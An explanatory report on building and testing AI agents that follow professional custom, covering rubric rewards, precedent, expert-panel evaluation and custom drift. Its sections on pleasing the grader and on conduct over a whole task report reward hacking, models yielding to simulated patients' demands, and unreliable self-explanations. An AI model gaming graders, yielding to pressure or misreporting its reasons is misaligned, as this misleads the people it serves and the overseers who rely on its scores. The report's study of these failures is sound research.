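*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes how an expert's remark can become a reward. The researchers work at Vanguard, an investment company, on an agent that turns questions into search queries. For example, a customer might ask whether a 2019 rule on withdrawals still applies, and the agent's query might leave out the year.

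An expert gives the query 0 out of 2 because the documents it found do not answer the question. The expert explains that the query dropped the date. Experts grade about 100 queries this way. Their reasons fall into four groups, and one becomes a criterion about keeping names, numbers and dates. The researchers write this criterion into a judge model's instructions, with descriptions of what earns 0, 1 or 2. They check the judge's scores against the experts' grades before using the scores in training.

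If the criterion has a quarter of the weight, a query that keeps the year scores 0.25 more on the rubric than one that loses it. The final reward combines the rubric with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer. If each counts for half, the year is worth 0.125 through the rubric. The agent writes eight queries for each question, and training compares each reward with the others:

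advantage = (reward − average of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

Queries with a positive advantage become more probable. If all eight rewards are equal, the agent learns nothing from that question. This happens often when the reward is pass or fail. An agent that succeeds one time in ten has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of failing all eight attempts. With graded criteria, it can still learn that one failed query was better than another.

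Bansal and colleagues found that the method improved two standard measures of search quality by up to 6% and 6.7% over pass-or-fail rewards. They tested it on general-knowledge questions, so the result is evidence that the method works, but not that the agent learned any custom of finance.

### Decided cases

An agent could keep experts' judgments as cases, each with its facts, decision and reasons, and consult them when it has to act. A rubric, by comparison, reduces each judgment to a number. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) review such proposals in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* and argue that precedent makes vague rules more concrete, because deciding each dispute settles how a rule applies to particular facts. By contrast, an AI company's guidance on a principle such as "uphold fairness" may contain only a few short scenarios.

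An autonomous tanker might be waiting at two knots for a pilot while a container ship comes out of port on a steady compass bearing. The agent searches its cases and finds *Evergreen*. It notes that *Alexandra 1* was also waiting and barely moving, and still had to keep clear under the crossing rules. It then looks for differences that mattered to the court. If the tanker were already lining up on her final approach to the channel, the exception would apply. After this check, the agent acts and records the case it relied on, so a mariner or lawyer can check the analogy.

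This approach doesn't require anyone to state a general rule, so it suits customs that exist mainly in judgments of particular cases, as Craswell thought many trade customs do. Its weakness is that judgments rarely cover customs that nobody disputes. A shipping company could fill some of the gaps by recording what its masters thought of ordinary encounters and near misses.

Kolt and colleagues caution that AI systems could not yet make the complex normative judgments that such analogies require, though they expect progress. They also note that models' explanations of their decisions are often unreliable. An agent might cite *Evergreen* to explain a turn it made for some other reason. Even then, a mariner could usefully check whether the case supports the turn.

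### Can experts put it into words?

Polanyi's point about tacit knowledge is an obvious objection to rubrics. If experts cannot fully state what they know, their criteria will be incomplete, and an agent that satisfies all of them may still perform badly.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical rubrics and had strong AI judges compare its answers with those of the untrained model. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. This shows that written criteria can miss a good deal, but an automated process generated these rubrics, and doctors might have written better ones.

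Bansal and colleagues' method partly answers this objection. Their experts judge real examples first and explain afterwards, which is easier than composing rules from nothing. Checking the results against the experts' grades can also reveal that an important criterion is missing. Comparisons and decided cases don't require anyone to state a rule. An officer who cannot explain her judgment can still say which of two manoeuvres she prefers, just as a cyclist who doesn't know the formula for balancing can see that a beginner is about to fall. These methods cannot recover knowledge that affects how experts act but not how they judge other people's actions.

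### Pleasing the grader

The other objection is that training rewards whatever the grader approves, and the grader may approve of bad practice. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a model trained with a weak AI judge increasingly earned points it did not deserve. In training on medical tasks, three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the model's newly gained credits early on and 65% later. A typical error was giving full credit to an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that judges sometimes give credit for a criterion even after researchers have removed the relevant information from the answer.

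A stronger judge reduces this problem considerably. With one, the share of undeserved credit stayed between 15 and 21% and did not grow. But a model can deserve every point it receives and still give bad advice.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum. The model's score for covering the criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, written by doctors and kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model produced almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text.

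This happens because a weighted sum lets points for easy criteria make up for missing an essential one. Suppose a rubric has four equal criteria, one for sending the baby to a doctor urgently and three for advice on fluids, clothing and rest. An answer that gives all the advice but omits the urgent referral still scores 0.75. A model can easily add a reminder about fluids, but deciding correctly about urgency takes clinical reasoning that it may not have. In the study's tests, naming an extra medical item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

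*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* addresses this by grouping related criteria and giving credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. In the invented example, the answer without the referral would then score 0. This is closer to the law, which treats the minimum standard as a requirement and would not excuse a missed emergency because the advice on fluids was good. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Rewriting the groups and adding conditions that cancel a group's credit, such as delaying urgent care, raised it to 36.8. That is still far below the untrained model's 54.1, partly because the groups' scores are added together and extra material still earns points.

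Other researchers change the rubric during or before training. Rubric Dropout randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so the model never trains on quite the same list twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training.

Simple imitation did better than any of the rewards in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. A model that learned from example answers released with the rubric data scored 66.3 on the doctors' criteria, but it did worse than before on separate tests of medical and scientific knowledge. Imitation came last, however, in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment. The results probably depend heavily on how good the examples are and how the developer turns judgments into rewards, so neither experiment settles whether it is better to learn from examples or from judgments.

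The damage in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* appeared on the doctors' criteria that the researchers had held back, not in the score the model was trained to raise. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) takes a similar precaution by using a second, stronger judge that has no part in training. A developer who uses every available practitioner's judgment as a reward will have none left to check the result.

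## How can an agent be tested when practitioners disagree?

Developers can test an agent against practitioners' judgments that were kept out of its training. In the simplest test, the developer puts each question to a panel of practitioners, treats the most popular answer as correct and counts how often the agent gives it. This works well when nearly everyone agrees. But Salter's six masters had seven views of one scenario, and accepting only one answer to a question like that treats a disputed custom as settled. An agent that gives the second most popular answer, chosen by 49 officers in 100, scores no better than one that gives an answer none of them would choose.

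Such a key also misjudges experts. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that the score another expert from the same profession should expect equals the fraction of experts who chose the majority's answer. If six in ten doctors agree on each question, a competent doctor should expect to score 60% and has almost no chance of getting at least 80 out of 100 questions right. If nine in ten agree, that chance is 99%.

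Elangovan and colleagues checked this by testing three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays that five others had labelled. The three matched the answer key 95% of the time where the five had been virtually unanimous, but only 63% of the time where the five had split three to two, when a coin flip would have scored 50%. Weak models were also harder to detect on the split cases. In spotting medical devices on the unanimous X-rays, the radiologists scored 0.98 on F1, a measure that counts both missed findings and false alarms, while Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 scored more than 0.22 lower. On the split X-rays, the radiologists scored 0.72 and the models scored slightly higher. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement.

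A score is easy to misread without this arithmetic. In *St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Consensus-Based Clinical Decision Validation*, three older models matched an international panel on 84 to 88% of the 25 questions where at least 80% of the experts had voted the same way, and on 54 to 59% of the other 114. The study suggests that the models did worse where decisions depend on experience. That may be true, but a panel member would also match the majority less often on the contested questions, so these figures cannot show that the models were worse than the experts on those questions.

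### Credit for minority answers

The script concordance test, which medical educators have used for decades, keeps the whole spread of the panel's answers. Each question describes a case, names a diagnosis or treatment that a doctor might be considering and adds one piece of new information. The person taking the test says how the information changes the case for that option, on a scale from −2 (much weaker) to +2 (much stronger). The panel answers the same questions, and its votes become the scoring key. For *Pain Management in Older Adults*, for example, 13 geriatricians who had no part in writing the questions set the key. The usual formula is:

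credit = panellists who chose the answer / panellists who chose the most popular answer

Suppose a woman is suddenly short of breath, and her doctor is considering a blood clot in the lung. The doctor then learns that she took a two-hour flight last week. Long flights raise the risk of clots, but two hours is not very long. Six of ten panellists answer +1, three answer 0 and one answers +2. An answer of +1 earns 6/6, or 1. An answer of 0 earns 3/6, or 0.5, and +2 earns 1/6, or about 0.17. The negative answers earn nothing.

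The average panellist scores (6 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.17) / 10, or about 0.77, while an agent that always gives the most popular answer scores 1. The panellists' average is inflated, because each one's own vote helped to set the key. It falls to 0.70 when each panellist is scored against the other nine.

A score above the panel's average is therefore weak evidence of better judgment, because the agent may just be good at predicting the most popular opinion. Two agents that have both learned the panel's 60:30:10 split can also get different scores. An agent that picks answers in those proportions will average 0.77, while one that always picks the most popular answer will get full marks.

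### Seven hundred and fifty uncertain cases

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues gave language models this kind of test in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (NEJM AI, 2025). According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, they used 750 questions from ten datasets, nine of which had not been public before. They compared ten models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully trained specialists).

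| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, matched or beat the students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. All the models did much worse than they usually do on multiple-choice medical exams. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, since a specialist who sides with a minority of the panel also loses marks. Comparing the models with attending physicians is more informative because both were scored against the same answer key.

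McCoy and colleagues also found that the models chose the extremes, −2 and +2, too often and failed to recognise information that should change nothing. ICT&Health's *Study* (2025) adds that models tried to explain irrelevant facts that an experienced doctor would have ignored. One possible explanation for the reasoning models' overuse of the extremes is that training models to reason in steps makes them less flexible. An early version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, seemed to support this, because o1-preview, a reasoning model, finished about five points behind GPT-4o. But in the final version o3, also a reasoning model, came first.

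These models are now old. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which McCoy co-wrote, tested newer models in a similar way. The test has 194 cases from the notes of a hospital emergency room, each with three to five possible diagnoses. Evidence arrives in stages, and at each stage the model scores how the new evidence affects a diagnosis, from −2 to +2, and ranks all the diagnoses again. Two emergency physicians scored every item independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two gave exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time.

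Mehandru and colleagues had too few physicians to give proportional credit, so they used weighted kappa (κ), which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and counts a large miss as worse than a near one. Seven of the eight models scored between 0.65 and 0.69, including GPT-5.2 at 0.68 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.66. Versions that reasoned at length did no better. The two physicians' rankings of the diagnoses at the end of a case had a correlation of 0.77 with each other, while the best model's rankings had a correlation of 0.63 with the agreed answer. The models had not closed the gap with physicians, although these models are now about a year old.

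The physicians' explanations helped the models a good deal. When Mehandru and colleagues added them for all the evidence so far, GPT-5.2 Thinking put the right diagnosis first in 88% of cases, up from 70%. Some of that gain may have come from explanations that hinted at which diagnosis mattered.

Results for the newest models come from a different kind of test, *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a benchmark made by the company Cortico. It uses 900 synthetic cases to test which patients a model would escalate for urgent care. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5, but its lead over the next four models, including GPT-6 Astra at 68.8, was too small to be reliable. These results are evidence about safe triage, but they do not settle whether the models now weigh ambiguous findings as specialists do.

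### Safe answers in the middle

Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) made the best-known criticism of script concordance tests in *Threats to Validity in the Use and Interpretation of Script Concordance Test Scores*. They reanalysed an earlier test and found that test-takers could have raised their scores sharply by never choosing −2 or +2. Someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of those who used the scale as intended.

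It is easy to see how this happens. The people who write these tests look for questions that divide experts, so the votes tend to gather near the middle. Suppose ten panellists vote on two questions like this:

| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on question 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Votes on question 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that answers 0 both times scores 3/4 on each question, the same as the average panellist. Another agent sees, as most of the panel did, that the evidence strengthens the diagnosis in question 1 and weakens it in question 2, but it answers +2 and −2 and scores 2/4 on each. The agent that noticed no effect in either question therefore scores higher.

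This makes McCoy's finding about extreme answers harder to interpret. The models may well have been overconfident, but a developer could raise a model's score without improving its medical judgment by telling it to avoid both ends of the scale. Researchers could check for this effect by merging −2 with −1 and +2 with +1 and scoring the same answers again. In the two invented questions, the agent that correctly judged the direction of the evidence would then score 1, and the agent that always answered 0 would score 0.5.

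Lineberry and colleagues also object that the usual scoring makes the key logically inconsistent. For example, if five panellists think a finding makes a disease more likely and four think it makes it less likely, both answers earn credit, though one group must be wrong. This objection is strong for questions of fact, which research on patients could settle, but much weaker for questions about what to do. An officer who turns 12 minutes before a closest approach and one who turns 15 minutes before can both be practising good seamanship.

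A different panel might also produce a different key, a weakness that Lineberry and colleagues say most studies of the test's reliability had ignored. If 60% of a profession would answer +1, more than a third of randomly chosen panels of ten will have five or fewer members who give that answer. The choice of members matters too. One of the two expert groups behind *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, had 90 physicians, 80 of them residents. Such a group's answers might mislead a developer who wants to know what experienced specialists accept.

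### HealthBench and its successors

Script concordance tests suit questions with a few fixed answers. For open-ended work, evaluators usually use a rubric. The best-known example is HealthBench, the OpenAI test whose conversations Gunjal and colleagues used for training. Arora, Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2025, using criteria written by 262 physicians from around the world. A response's score is the points it earns, including negative points for harmful or unhelpful content, divided by the points available for good content.

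According to Mehandru and colleagues, frontier models reached only 32% on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) still found HealthBench among the hardest open-ended tests in *Medmarks*, their suite of 30 medical benchmarks. They replaced the original grader, GPT-4.1, with GPT-5 mini, which is cheaper and faster. Changing the grader can affect the results. While choosing graders, they found that Gemini 3 Flash was far too lenient when it had to give a numerical mark. Anyone comparing two HealthBench scores therefore needs to know whether the same model graded both.

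The newer benchmarks use criteria specific to each patient. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, followed 405 people with a cancer of the upper throat from their first tests to their check-ups after treatment. They tested 30 models at 941 points in these patients' care, showing each model only the evidence available at the time. The team produced 17,688 criteria by filling in templates with each patient's details.

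Overall decision-quality scores ranged from 29.8 to 85.6 out of 100, with GPT-5.1 highest. The best score in staging, classifying how far the cancer has spread, was only 56. Staging follows a published classification, so disagreement about custom probably explains little of that result. A test that mixes explicit rules with professional judgment should report a separate score for each, because a developer would fix the two kinds of error differently.

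Rubrics can also favour the wrong style of answer. In a study in the journal *Science*, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 89% on questions about managing patients, against 34% for doctors. The blogger allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, objects that the rubric added up points for 22 items and did not penalise unnecessary tests. A model that lists everything will therefore beat a doctor who names the three tests the patient needs. HealthBench's negative points reduce this problem, but only for unnecessary items that a physician anticipated.

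### How often graders agree

A rubric is useful only if different graders would give the same answer roughly the same marks. Zhang and colleagues had three clinicians mark 108 answers, then compared the clinicians' marks with the AI grader's. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) made a similar comparison with three physicians and 159 questions on 53 diseases. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two clinicians read 95 conversations with simulated emergency patients and judged whether the model had given in to what the patient wanted. Three AI judges voted on the same conversations.

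| Study | What the graders judged | Experts with one another | AI grader with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Criteria for cancer care | 84.0% | 80.1% |
| *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* | Criteria for 53 diseases | κ = 0.81 | κ = 0.86 |
| *SycoEval-EM* | Whether the model gave in | κ = 0.94 | κ = 0.96 and 0.94 |
| *SycoEval-EM* | Whether it refused appropriately | κ = 0.90 | κ = 0.87 and 0.77 |

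On these tasks, an AI grader agrees with doctors about as well as they agree with one another. The second study gives its grader a slight advantage by comparing it with the majority vote of three physicians, which is steadier than any one physician's judgment. Agreement also depends on how much judgment a criterion requires. On criteria about a patient's current condition and whether the evidence was sufficient, Zhang's clinicians agreed with one another only 69% of the time, and the AI grader agreed with them at the same rate. Judging whether a model had given in was easier than judging whether it had refused in the right way, where the AI judges were more generous than either clinician.

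These figures measure agreement about whether an answer meets a criterion, and doctors can agree on that while disagreeing about whether the criterion describes good care. Suppose one doctor writes the criterion "recommends a scan within 24 hours". Three others will probably agree on whether an answer meets it, even if two of them would have waited a week. A rubric can hide a disputed custom just as a single answer key does. The emergency physicians in *ER-Reason* were judging the medical questions themselves, and they agreed exactly only about half the time.

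Panels that judge overall quality can differ even more. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a second panel of experts re-marked 30 cases. On both measures of agreement, it scored about 0.4 with the first panel for the main diagnosis and no more than 0.15 for the list of alternatives. A jury of AI models agreed with the first panel more closely than the second panel did. Consistent AI grading is valuable, but the jury may have learned the first panel's preferences without getting any closer to the custom of the profession. The two panels disagreed too much to show whether this had happened.

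### Three ways to pass

Developers also have to decide how much agreement with the panel is enough. An agent could pass by matching the majority, by staying within what a responsible minority accepts, or by avoiding what nearly everyone condemns. The last two standards can't be applied using script concordance votes alone, because the votes record only each panellist's first choice. An officer who would turn to starboard may think slowing down is equally good or reckless. Each panellist therefore also has to mark every option as acceptable or not.

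Suppose ten officers judge ten encounters with four possible manoeuvres in each, and for simplicity the votes are the same every time:

| Manoeuvre | First choice of | Acceptable to |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

Two invented navigation agents take the test. Heron chooses A seven times, C twice and D once. Osprey chooses A four times, B five times and D once. Suppose also that three officers in ten count as a responsible minority and nine in ten as nearly everyone.

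| Rule for passing an encounter | Heron | Osprey |
|---|---|---|
| Match the majority's first choice | 7 | 4 |
| Do something at least three officers accept | 7 | 9 |
| Avoid what at least nine officers condemn | 9 | 9 |

Heron is ahead under the majority rule, Osprey is ahead under the minority rule, and they tie under the rule against condemned actions. Script concordance scoring would put Heron ahead, by 0.73 to 0.65, although eight of the ten officers condemn two of Heron's manoeuvres and all ten condemn a third.

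In published studies, too, results depend on the scoring rule. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* compared models with the St. Gallen panel's votes on breast cancer in 2025. The models gave the panel's most popular answer 54 to 64% of the time, and one of its two most popular answers 77 to 89% of the time. Some of the increase is automatic, since two answers are easier to match than one, though the second range excludes yes-or-no questions, where either answer would match. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* examined 160 chatbot answers, 68 of which differed from the experts' majority view. Reviewers had safety concerns about 49 of those 68, so a majority rule would also fail 19 answers that raised no such concerns.

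The majority rule is right for customs that are valuable because everyone does the same thing. In the three-ship roundabout, for example, an agent should turn to starboard because the others will. For most other professional decisions, the minority rule seems better. It is the closest to English law since *Bolam*, and it allows an agent to choose one respectable treatment over another without being penalized.

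The minority rule lacks a clear threshold because no court has said how many practitioners make a responsible body. Small panels are also a poor way to measure minority views. If a fifth of a profession accepts a practice, a random panel of ten will include fewer than three people who accept it about two times in three. A developer who applies the minority rule needs a panel of several dozen, or should at least ask the members whether they know of respected colleagues who would follow the practice.

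The rule against condemned actions is too lenient to be the only test because it would pass Heron's two poor manoeuvres. It works better as an extra condition that no amount of good conduct can offset. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) take this approach in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* by flagging safety-critical errors separately, though they have not yet tested whether raters apply the flag consistently. The flag would also prompt a closer look at the one manoeuvre in each agent's record that every officer condemned. If Heron's was merely discourteous and Osprey's nearly caused a collision, the tie in the table would mean very little.

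None of the three rules protects against a bad custom, because a panel of officers from the foggy coast would probably accept 18 knots. The developer still needs the written rules and evidence about risk.

### Does the agent know that a question is open?

An agent that recognises a disputed question can ask a human, explain the alternatives or leave a wider margin. A test can measure whether the agent recognises the dispute separately from which answer it chooses. In *AcuityBench* (2026), a physician reviewed 20 highly ambiguous cases about how urgently a patient needed care. The physician agreed with the panel's middle answer in only six cases and with GPT-5.4 in ten, but rated the model's account of the uncertainty at least 4 out of 5 in all 20. The model and the physician apparently recognised the same difficulty but often resolved it differently. One reviewer is not much evidence, but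 the method is good and would be easy to repeat with officers.

In *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, İyigün, Dünki and colleagues found that models could roughly rank proposals by how much experts supported them. But the models did not reliably separate proposals experts agreed on from contested ones, mainly because they tended to endorse everything.

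For the same reason, a developer should not replace the panel with repeated runs of a model. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* gave older models 180 pathology questions on which 24 human experts had already voted. The experts had reached agreement on 141. Five differently worded prompts to GPT-4, at its least random setting, produced agreement on 179, and Llama 3's answers agreed on all 180. A panel made up of such runs would hide the disagreement in almost any profession.

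### Conduct over a whole task

An agent taking a written test knows there is something to decide, but at work it often has to notice this for itself. On the foggy coast, an agent might correctly answer a question about whether to call the master and still not call at two in the morning, because no one has prompted it to consider calling.

Zhang and colleagues measured something close to this by keeping the patients and criteria the same and changing only the request. When they asked a broad question instead of a focused one, the quality of decisions fell in all 30 models, typically by about 10 points. In planning the first tests, one model included a biopsy and a search for distant spread when the request was focused, but left out both when it was broad. A low score on a broad question does not always mean bad advice, since a doctor might also answer a short question briefly. Detailed checklists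 raised the quality of decisions slightly, but in 28 of the 30 models they also led to more claims that the patient's record did not support.

Many of the failures were omissions. When planning tests, the models left out a required decision for 33.4% of the criteria and made a wrong one for only 0.3%. A test that offers a list of options would miss most of these omissions, because the list reminds the agent of what it might have forgotten.

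Mistakes also build up over a task. In *ER-Reason*, all the models became less accurate as evidence accumulated, probably because errors in their earlier rankings carried over. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that 21 models were good at naming the diagnosis when they had comprehensive information but poor at listing the possibilities when they had little. An agent that chooses its own diagnostic tests has to start with little information, where these models did poorly. Even if each step is acceptable, the whole may not be, as when a treatment mixes two schools of medicine.

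Other people also put pressure on an agent. In *SycoEval-EM*, clinicians judged that the models had given in to the patient in about 45% of the conversations they read. A model that would refuse a request in a written exam might grant it after a patient has asked four times.

Scores on written tests are an imperfect guide to performance at work. Kim and Yoon (2025) collected 702 clinical evaluations of 85 models and found a correlation of only 0.59 between scores on medical question-answering tests and clinical performance. People who read only the headlines can miss this difference. After the *Science* study prompted claims that AI had outperformed doctors in emergency-room decisions, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task had been to offer a second opinion on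 the diagnosis, without managing any patients in real time.

Simulations come closer to real work. Seamanship metrics already score a ship's whole track through an encounter, and some medical benchmarks have agents work through electronic health records. Warner and colleagues ran one of these benchmarks and looked at 70 tasks that a smaller Qwen model completed and a larger one failed. In 51 of them, the larger model referred to the wrong patient. A question about the right treatment for a given patient would not have revealed this error.

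A panel could watch an agent stand a full night watch in a simulator and mark everything it did or neglected to do, such as posting a lookout. This would test the custom much more directly, but it would take a lot of the experts' time. Zhang's three clinicians each made about 2,000 ratings to mark written answers about only 12 patients.

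## How do customs change, and how can an agent keep up?

A panel's judgments describe a custom as it stood when the panel met. An agent may keep steering ships or treating patients for years after that, while customs change because practitioners read new studies, buy new equipment, grow careless or lose a case in court. Some of these changes are dated and documented. Others are custom drift, which is change, for better or worse, that nobody formally decided to make. An agent should follow some changes and resist others, so its developer has to find out which kind is happening.

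### New evidence, new equipment and new rulings

Doctors began giving women hormones after the menopause in the 1940s, to delay the effects of ageing. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) describes what followed. Studies in the 1970s linked oestrogen on its own to cancer of the womb lining, and doctors added progesterone to reduce the risk. By the 1990s, the hormones were the most commonly prescribed medicines. The Women's Health Initiative then compared them with a placebo and found a mixture of risks and benefits that did not justify using them to prevent chronic disease. An agent trained on prescriptions from 1995 would have learned to recommend them for that purpose.

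This was a medical reversal, in which a trial finds that an established practice is no better than an earlier or lesser one. Reversals are common among tested practices. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in one leading journal and found 363 that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40.2%) reversed the practice and 138 (38.0%) reaffirmed it. Herrera-Perez and colleagues later found 396 reversals among 1,644 randomised trials of established practice in three journals, or about 24%, after removing cases that a systematic review had contradicted. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals among 495 such trials in cancer journals, or 13%.

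These figures don't measure how much of medical custom is wrong, because researchers don't pick practices to test at random and may prefer the doubtful ones. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* found few reversals in that specialty's guidelines, but a custom can look stable because nobody has checked it, and the paper warns that most of the recommendations rest on weak evidence and that researchers may rarely test them.

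New equipment can change a custom before anyone knows whether it helps. The same article gives the example of the bispectral index monitor, which anaesthetists use to detect whether a patient is becoming aware during an operation. Half of US operating rooms used one by 2007. A large randomised study in 2008 found no difference between it and a standardised way of monitoring sedation. The tug owners who bought radios before *The T.J. Hooper* made a better choice, but purchase records would have looked much the same in both cases.

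A court can change the required conduct in a day, as the UK Supreme Court did when it ruled on the crossing rules in *Evergreen*. Such a change should be the easiest for an agent to follow, since the judgment is dated and includes the court's reasons. An agent that learns only from ship tracks could still miss it, because officers who haven't heard of the judgment will keep navigating as they did before.

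### The locality rule

Customs also differ from place to place. American malpractice law used to allow for this through the locality rule, which compared a doctor with others in the same or a similar community. In *Small v. Howard* (1880), a village doctor had treated a severe wrist wound, and the highest court in Massachusetts held him to the skill of ordinary doctors in similar places, not that of eminent city surgeons. This standard was reasonable when a country doctor had few colleagues and no hospital nearby.

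The same court abandoned the rule in *Brune v. Belinkoff* (1968). An anaesthetist in New Bedford, about 50 miles from Boston, had given a woman in childbirth 8 milligrams of a spinal anaesthetic, and her left leg remained weak and numb. He testified that this was the customary dose in New Bedford, but other medical witnesses said that good practice required 5 milligrams or less. The trial judge had told the jury that the anaesthetist had to meet only New Bedford's standard, even if its doctors were half as skilled as Boston's. The higher court ordered a new trial under a general standard for the profession, though it let juries consider what resources a doctor had.

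An agent can use that distinction too. If a hospital has no scanner, or the traffic off Skagen leaves no room for a two-mile pass, the agent should follow the local practice because conditions differ. If doctors in two cities give similar patients different doses of the same drug, at least one group may be wrong. The developer also needs to record where each example came from, since some US states still apply a version of the locality rule.

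### How a safety margin erodes

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes how technical experts at NASA came to accept faults that had once alarmed them, a process she calls the normalization of deviance. Her first case was the space shuttle *Challenger*. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets against hot gas. On earlier flights, gas had damaged some of the rings, which the engineers had not expected. Each time, NASA went through roughly the same steps:

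1. Engineers found damage after a flight.
2. They formally recorded it as a possible danger.
3. They studied the evidence and tried a repair, such as a heat-resistant putty.
4. NASA formally accepted the remaining risk.
5. The shuttle flew again and returned safely.

Each review started from the damage that NASA had accepted in the last one and accepted only a little more, so nobody had to decide to fly with badly eroded seals. The warnings were also hard to interpret. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, and engineers thought they had solved the problem. Others were weak, because they arose in circumstances so unusual that nobody expected a repeat. Eventually damage became so routine that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted.

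Vaughan adds two conditions that kept this going. Budgets and launch schedules left no time for a thorough study of a problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate, and senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for information, so they mostly approved the engineers' conclusions.

The evening before the January 1986 launch, with a forecast of 22°F overnight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, recommended a delay. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that they advised against launching below 53°F. But they supported this with data they had previously used to justify launches, as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* explains. Gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F, which seemed to weaken the link with cold. The company's managers overruled the engineers. *Challenger* took off at 36°F and broke apart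 after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board.

Vaughan found that the apparent violations she examined followed NASA's own rules, though she had expected misconduct. The process also continued despite an official attempt to correct it. After the accident, NASA set up a new safety office but did not give it the direct authority the investigating commission had asked for, and budget decisions in Washington undermined other reforms. In 2003, NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* to another fault it had learned to accept, foam that broke off the fuel tank and struck the wing.

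Practice can also move away from written rules that stay the same. In April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook attributes the accident partly to practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". The safety magazine ISHN outlines his four stages of drift. To illustrate them, suppose a company requires two people on a ship's bridge at night.

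- **Designed:** The company writes the rule for crowded water, where one person's mistake quickly affects everyone else.
- **Engineered:** Crews follow it everywhere, including on empty seas where it makes little difference.
- **Applied:** On quiet nights, the second person starts doing paperwork below. Nothing goes wrong, and soon every crew does it.
- **Failed:** The ship meets heavy traffic, and the officer needs help from someone who is no longer there.

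Each adjustment makes sense to the people who make it. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* attributes drift to a mismatch between general, fixed rules and local tasks that keep changing. According to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, the daily flight orders in Iraq did not describe the helicopter flight in detail, and air controllers did not tell the fighter pilots about it. Investigators spent almost two years on the case and found no single culprit.

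A developer could detect practical drift by comparing conduct with the written rules. But this might have found little wrong at NASA, where the official standard changed along with the practice. Not every departure from a procedure is erosion, either. *Rasmussen and practical drift* points out that procedures for complex work are always incomplete and that staff must sometimes deviate from them, which is also why the COLREGs have Rule 2(b).

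### Do models give superseded advice?

Several studies have used medicine to test whether language models keep up, because medical bodies publish dated revisions. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collected 512 questions on which the conclusion of a systematic review had changed. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence that long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, while a 2019 update found that they may help slightly. Eight models gave the outdated verdict 32 to 41% of the time. A random guess among the three possible verdicts would pick the outdated one a third of the time, so this is weaker evidence of outdated knowledge than it appears.

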